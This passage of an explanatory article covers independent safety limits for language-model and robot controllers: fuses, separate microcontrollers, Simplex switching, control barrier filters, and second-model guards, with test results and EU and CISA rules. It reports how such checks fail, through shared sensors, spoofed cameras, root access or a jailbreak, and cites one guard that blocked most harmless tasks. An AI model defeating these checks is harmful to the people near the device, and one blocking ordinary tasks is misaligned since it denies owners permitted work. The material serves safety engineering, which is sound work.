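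A manufacturer could do this before selling the home controller. During a trial in ordinary homes, the gateway could record which of the model's commands the list would block, and the owners could mark which of those should have been allowed. If owners wanted 25 degrees every week, raising the limit by one degree would reduce safety only slightly. If they wanted the model to unlock the door for visitors, the manufacturer could add a permission for one visitor at one agreed time, rather than letting the model unlock the door at any time.

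## Safety limits that do not depend on the model

The home controller's heater needs a safeguard that still works if the gateway fails or an intruder takes it over. Safety engineers follow the rule that a safeguard must not use the part whose failure it guards against. For example, even a carefully written program that compares the thermometer's reading with a maximum does not protect against a thermometer that reads too low.

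A common cause is a single fault that leads to danger and also disables the safeguard. Identical copies are especially prone to such faults. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system for automating critical engineering work, cites the nuclear industry's experience with digital controls, where the main common-cause concern is a software fault that every copy contains. The established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes a similar point about machine learning, where duplicate computers can share both errors and design faults. A second copy of the home controller's model would probably respond to a false temperature reading much as the first does.

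### From a software filter to a thermal fuse

The least independent safeguard is a software filter on the same computer as the model. It is cheap and easy to update, and it can use all the data the computer receives, including camera images. It can catch an obvious mistake, such as a command for full heat when the room is already at 24°C. But it shares the model's processor, memory and power supply, and usually its sensors. An intruder with root access can switch it off, and an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts the model's calculations may also disrupt the filter's.

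*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) presents a safety filter for vision-language-action models (VLAs) that uses the model's own attention, the internal values that reflect how strongly the model relies on each part of a picture. The filter therefore doesn't need another vision system, but a flipped bit that corrupts those values could mislead both the model and the filter.

A safety controller is a simple, separate controller or circuit that can override the model's commands. In the home controller, it could be a second microcontroller with its own thermometer, placed between the main computer and the heater. It would cut the current whenever the room is above 26 degrees, and its program would be short enough for an engineer to check every case. To be independent, it needs firmware that the main computer cannot replace and a switch of its own. If it shared a relay with the main computer and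 the relay's contacts stuck together, neither could turn the heater off.

Physical limits work without software. A thermal fuse contains a part that melts at a fixed temperature and breaks the heater's circuit. A clutch that slips above a certain torque, or turning force, limits how hard a robot arm can push. Feng and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, lists limits on force, pressure and energy based on what the human body can withstand. An emergency stop that sends a message over Wi-Fi is less independent than one that cuts the motors' power through its own wiring, as the flaws in the Vision 60 robot showed.

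The table shows which of these safeguards would keep the heater from starting a fire:

| Safeguard | Room thermometer reads too low | Memory error in the main computer | Intruder with root access to the main computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software filter using the same thermometer | Fails | May fail | Fails |
| Microcontroller with its own thermometer and switch | Works | Works | Works if the intruder cannot change its firmware |
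| Thermal fuse in the heater | Works | Works | Works |

The fuse is the most independent safeguard but also the crudest. It melts only when the heater itself becomes dangerously hot, so a room could stay at an uncomfortable 35 degrees without triggering it. Once it melts, the heater stays off until someone replaces the fuse, so pipes could freeze in winter. Cutting the power is even less suitable for a humanoid robot, which may fall on somebody, or for a drone in flight. A manufacturer can combine safeguards by setting the gateway's limit at 24 degrees and the microcontroller's at 26, and including the fuse to prevent a fire if both fail.

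### How a common cause weakens a cutoff

In the earlier example where the model set the heater's power directly, a low reading led to a fire in 0.5 percent of years. This amounts to 0.005 dangerous demands a year, where a demand is an occasion on which a safeguard has to act. Suppose the manufacturer adds a thermal cutoff that fails once in 1,000 demands:

> Fires per year = 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.000005

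Each home would then have a fire about once in 200,000 years instead of once in 200. But suppose that 5 percent of the demands come from a cause that also disables the cutoff, such as a power surge that damages the electronics of both the thermometer and the cutoff. In those cases the cutoff always fails:

> Fires per year = 0.005 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00025

At this rate, 10,000 homes would have two or three fires a year, about 50 times as many as with a fully independent cutoff, which would allow one every 20 years. Without any cutoff, there would be 50 a year.

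If the cutoff failed once in 10,000 demands instead of once in 1,000, the number of fires would fall by less than 2 percent, whereas removing half of the shared causes would cut it by almost half. Tests of the cutoff alone would not reveal the shared causes, because on a test bench with a clean power supply it would fail once in 1,000 demands, the rate its maker stated.

IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, grades rarely used safeguards by how likely they are to fail when needed. The lowest of its four levels allows up to one failure in 10 demands, and the highest allows fewer than one in 10,000. Its methods also account for common causes of failure, so a manufacturer that follows the standard has to look for them.

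### The Simplex architecture

A cutoff can only turn the heater off, but the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* credits to a 2001 publication by Sha, can keep the device running when the model loses control. It combines a complex controller that performs well but cannot be fully verified, a simple, verified controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. The complex controller operates the device until conditions approach a safety limit, and then the decision module switches to the simple one. Engineers have used the same idea in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

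In the home controller, the language model could be the complex controller and set the heater's power based on the weather, the price of electricity and the family's calendar. The simple controller could be an ordinary thermostat that turns the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21.

Suppose the room must never exceed 30 degrees. The decision module must switch control from the model to the thermostat before the room reaches 30, because a hot radiator keeps warming the room after the current stops. If this leftover heat adds at most 1 degree, and the room can warm by 0.1 degrees between checks, the module must switch at 30 − 1 − 0.1 = 28.9 degrees. Below that temperature, the thermostat can always keep the room within the limit, whatever the model has just done. The module could return control to the model once the room has cooled to, say, 25 degrees. The gap between the two temperatures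 keeps the module from switching back and forth every minute.

The calculation has to allow for the worst case that engineers cannot rule out. If they can prove only that the radiator adds less than 3 degrees, the module has to switch at 26.9, and it takes control from the model in many situations that the model would have handled safely. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system intended to make such unnecessary switches less common. It recalculates the safe region from the current situation while a robot is moving, and can switch between several simple controllers. In path-following tests with a mobile robot, it maintained safety when the team introduced faults and when the complex controller had been trained to imitate examples.

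Simplex suits language models because the decision module only has to check the state of the device, not interpret the model's reasoning. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes an extension called Black-Box Simplex for controllers whose inner workings are unavailable, such as a model that a manufacturer rents from a cloud company. Realistic systems with learned parts still cannot be completely verified, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), so checks during operation are a practical complement to testing.

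However, few products built on large models have this structure. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that such products increasingly have layers of safety checks but usually lack a certified operating region and a verified fallback. A verified fallback is hard to define for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but a heater can use a thermostat that costs a few dollars.

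The decision module still needs an accurate temperature reading. If it used the same thermometer as the model, and that thermometer read 5 degrees too low, the module would register a 33-degree room as 28 degrees and leave the model in control.

### Control barrier filters

A Simplex system replaces the model's commands completely when it intervenes. A control barrier filter changes each command as little as possible, which is useful for a robot arm that has to go around a cup and then continue its task.

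Engineers first describe the situation with numbers, written x, such as the positions of the arm and the cup. They then choose a function h(x) that is at least 0 in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. At each moment, the filter solves this problem:

> Choose the command closest to the model's, such that the rate of change of h(x) is at least −α × h(x)

Here α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition allows h to fall quickly when h is large, more slowly as it approaches 0, and not at all when it reaches 0.

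Suppose an arm is moving straight towards a cup and must stay at least 10 centimetres away. Then h is the distance to the cup minus 10 centimetres, and it falls at exactly the speed at which the arm approaches. With α set to 2 per second, the highest permitted speed is 2 × h. The model asks for 40 centimetres per second throughout:

| Distance to the cup | h | Highest permitted speed | Command after filtering |
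|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 50 cm | 100 cm/s | 40 cm/s |
| 30 cm | 20 cm | 40 cm/s | 40 cm/s |
| 20 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm/s | Stop |

If the filter runs 20 times a second, h can shrink by at most 10 percent in each step. It can approach 0 but never become negative, so an arm that starts in a safe state and carries out its commands exactly will never touch the cup.

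This proof assumes that x is correct. Suppose a faulty depth camera makes the cup appear 40 centimetres farther away than it is. When the true distance is 20 centimetres, the filter calculates an h of 50 and allows the full 40 centimetres per second. The arm hits the cup half a second later. At impact, the measured distance is 40 centimetres and the filter still permits 60 centimetres per second, so it never intervenes. The false distance may also be why the model commanded such a high speed.

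In this example, the filter still prevents a collision as long as the camera overestimates the distance by less than the 10-centimetre margin. Designers can enlarge the margin to cover the errors they expect from a properly working camera. A larger margin doesn't protect against an attacker who can create an error that exceeds it, and a very large margin would keep the arm from reaching anything on a crowded table.

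### Tests on robot arms

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a control barrier filter to π0.5, a vision-language-action model. A separate vision-language model names the object most likely to get in the way, other software locates it in the camera images, and a depth camera measures its shape. The filter then encloses the robot's gripper and the obstacle in imaginary egg-shaped shells and keeps the shells from touching.

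The team tested the filter in 1,600 simulated attempts at household tasks with obstacles. When the gripper could both move and turn, the filter raised the share of attempts without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 percent. It also raised the share of completed tasks from 57.8 to 67.5 percent, partly because the arm without the filter often knocked over objects that then hid what it needed to pick up. On the longest tasks, though, completion fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent.

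Nearly a third of the attempts with the filter still included a collision, despite the mathematical guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the system identifies the obstacle correctly and encloses all of it in the shell. Hu's team traced the remaining collisions mainly to the system naming the wrong object, locating it inaccurately, or discarding so many measured points that the obstacle appeared too small. The filter also protected only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could hit something. These perception errors occurred with working simulated cameras, and a faulty or spoofed camera would presumably cause more.

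Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested the same kind of filter on a real arm. It had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always in the direct path. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every attempt. With one, it never did. But the filter often kept the arm from finishing the task, as the completion rates show:

| Set-up | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
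|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter (always a collision) | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Filter, after training on varied paths | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Filter, after training on avoiding obstacles | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so a 5-point difference is a single attempt. The drop for π0.5 is much too large to be chance. The filter pushed the arm away from the paths in the VLA's training examples, and the VLA often failed to resume the task from these unfamiliar positions. Training it on the same number of examples but with more varied paths solved much of the problem. A manufacturer that adds a filter to a finished robot may therefore have to retrain the model, or customers may switch the filter off because the robot no longer works.

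π0.5 still needed the filter after training on varied paths. When the team removed it, the arm avoided a collision in 80 percent of attempts at the sponge task with familiar obstacles and 50 percent with unfamiliar ones.

Telling a VLA to be careful is also a poor substitute for these limits. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) reports that written safety instructions can have little effect on a VLA's movements. It describes a separate filter that takes such an instruction, for example to avoid a particular object, and estimates from camera images whether the next movement will lead to a violation. The filter reduced violations in three kinds of simulated task and worked to some extent with instructions it had not been trained on. But it is itself a learned model that processes the images with part of π0.5, and its estimates can be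 wrong. It is therefore more flexible than a fixed limit, but less independent of the VLA, and it provides no proof of safety.

### A second model as the guard

Some hazards are difficult to express as a distance or a temperature. For example, turning on a microwave is dangerous if it contains a metal fork. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard for such cases, in which a second vision-language model checks each action a robot's model proposes.

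The guard compares the current scene with stored examples of dangerous and harmless situations and writes a short rule in program code, such as a ban on turning on the microwave with a fork inside. Ordinary software then evaluates the rule and blocks any action that would break it. The guard also checks recent steps for anything left undone, such as a stove that the robot turned on and should have turned off by now, and adds the missing step to the plan.

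The main tests used three GPT-4o agents in a simulated home. The averages below compare the guard with two earlier guards, ThinkSafe and AgentSpec. ThinkSafe asks a model whether each action is harmful, and AgentSpec applies rules written by people.

| Guard | Dangerous tasks carried out | Long tasks planned safely | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 10.0% | 96.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 6.0% | 24.1% |
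| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 9.3% | 91.2% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 36.7% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe stopped most of the dangerous tasks but also about three-quarters of the harmless ones, which makes it too restrictive for a kitchen. AgentSpec interfered little but missed most of the hazards. RoboSafe did much better on both counts, though it lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 7 percentage points. Even with RoboSafe, almost two-thirds of the plans were unsafe or incomplete in long tasks, where the danger comes from a sequence of actions. The guard and the agents used models that are now old, and newer ones would presumably improve all of these figures.

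The guard is only partly independent of the robot's model. When an attacker used a jailbreak to manipulate the agents' instructions, the agents carried out 5.2 percent of the dangerous tasks with the guard, compared with 86.9 percent without it. The team attributes this to the guard's reliance on the scene and the robot's recent actions, which the jailbreak did not change. But both models receive the same observations. If the camera freezes just before someone leaves a fork in the microwave, neither model has any information about the fork.

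Other guards check only the plan. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that RoboGuard, which works before the robot starts moving, reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent. But a plan to carry a pan across an empty kitchen can pass the check and become dangerous when a child runs in, and then something else has to stop the robot.

Even a guard that misses 2.5 percent of hazards fails 25 times as often as the cutoff in the home controller example. The comparison is rough, because the cutoff's failure rate is hypothetical and the guard was tested on requests chosen to be dangerous, but it suggests that a model-based guard is better used alongside a fuse than instead of one.

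### Official guidance and law

On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from the US and six allied countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as factory controls, building management systems and door access systems. The guidance says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may be unreliable and can invent information.

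The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment in such plants unless a person is involved, though they do not oppose all use of AI there. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise plants to have a way to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so. They also advise plants to prefer sending data out to the AI over giving it lasting access to the control network. CISA addresses this voluntary advice to operators of critical infrastructure.

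Models have improved greatly since that guidance appeared, so their unreliability is now a weaker reason for separate safety limits. The argument for keeping those limits independent of the model is as strong as before, because a model that never made a mistake of its own could still receive a false temperature reading or run on a damaged memory chip.

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, on functional safety and AI systems, is a technical report, so it provides information and sets no requirements. It covers three situations: AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A thermal cutoff on a heater run by a language model is an example of the second. Feng and colleagues cite the report as a departure from the old practice of treating accidents and attacks as separate fields.

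The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly. There is no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG. Besides the duty to withstand malicious interference, the regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. A machine that continues to learn must stay within defined limits however its behaviour changes.

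The regulation also requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Lawyers may disagree about whether this covers a model whose weights no longer change after training. Robot makers can avoid the question by leaving safety to a conventional controller or a slipping clutch, so the rule gives them a reason to keep the model out of the safety function. The rule would probably not affect the home controller, because household electrical appliances generally come under other EU laws.

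According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment has made the Machinery Regulation, since 27 July 2026, the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The detailed requirements for such AI are to be added to the regulation instead of applying through the EU's AI Act.

Those requirements do not exist yet. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a critical commentary, notes that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add them. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake for people but fails to recognise a worker, with no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The gap is partial, since the provisions on corruption, defined limits and outside assessment apply from January 2027. The rules still missing are mainly the AI Act's more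 specific duties, such as those on data quality.

### Hazards that a fixed limit cannot catch

With an independent cutoff, the home controller's expected loss from heater fires would fall from $100 a year to 10 cents. The expected loss from the lock would stay at $4 a year and make up nearly all of the remaining total.

No fuse or torque limit can determine whether a door should be unlocked. The bolt moves at the same speed and with the same force whether it lets a family out of a fire or a burglar into the house. A control barrier filter would need a function h that is negative when a burglar is outside and positive when a neighbour is, and nobody can calculate h from the position of the bolt. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in self-driving cars, where most such filters check for collisions and other immediate dangers but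 not whether a command still allows the car to complete its trip.

Independent evidence can confirm or rule out some reasons for opening a door. A smoke detector wired directly to the lock could prevent the model from opening the door because of a supposed fire when there is no smoke, so a broken thermometer alone could no longer cause the door to open. The detector would not help decide whether to let in a man who says he is the plumber.

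Fixed limits also cover only the hazards that someone foresaw. Most baths have an overflow drain because overflowing is a familiar hazard, and the drain works just as well when a language model leaves the tap running. No comparable device stops a robot from pouring a glass of water over a laptop, one of the dangerous tasks in the RoboSafe tests. The movement is slow and gentle and involves no collision, so a torque limit and a collision filter would allow it. A second model might recognise the danger if the camera is working.

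Owners may also have a cutoff bypassed if it trips too easily, just as they may give a restricted assistant full access. Manufacturers can make bypassing less likely by using a self-resetting cutoff for moderate overheating and a one-time fuse only for temperatures that a working heater never reaches.
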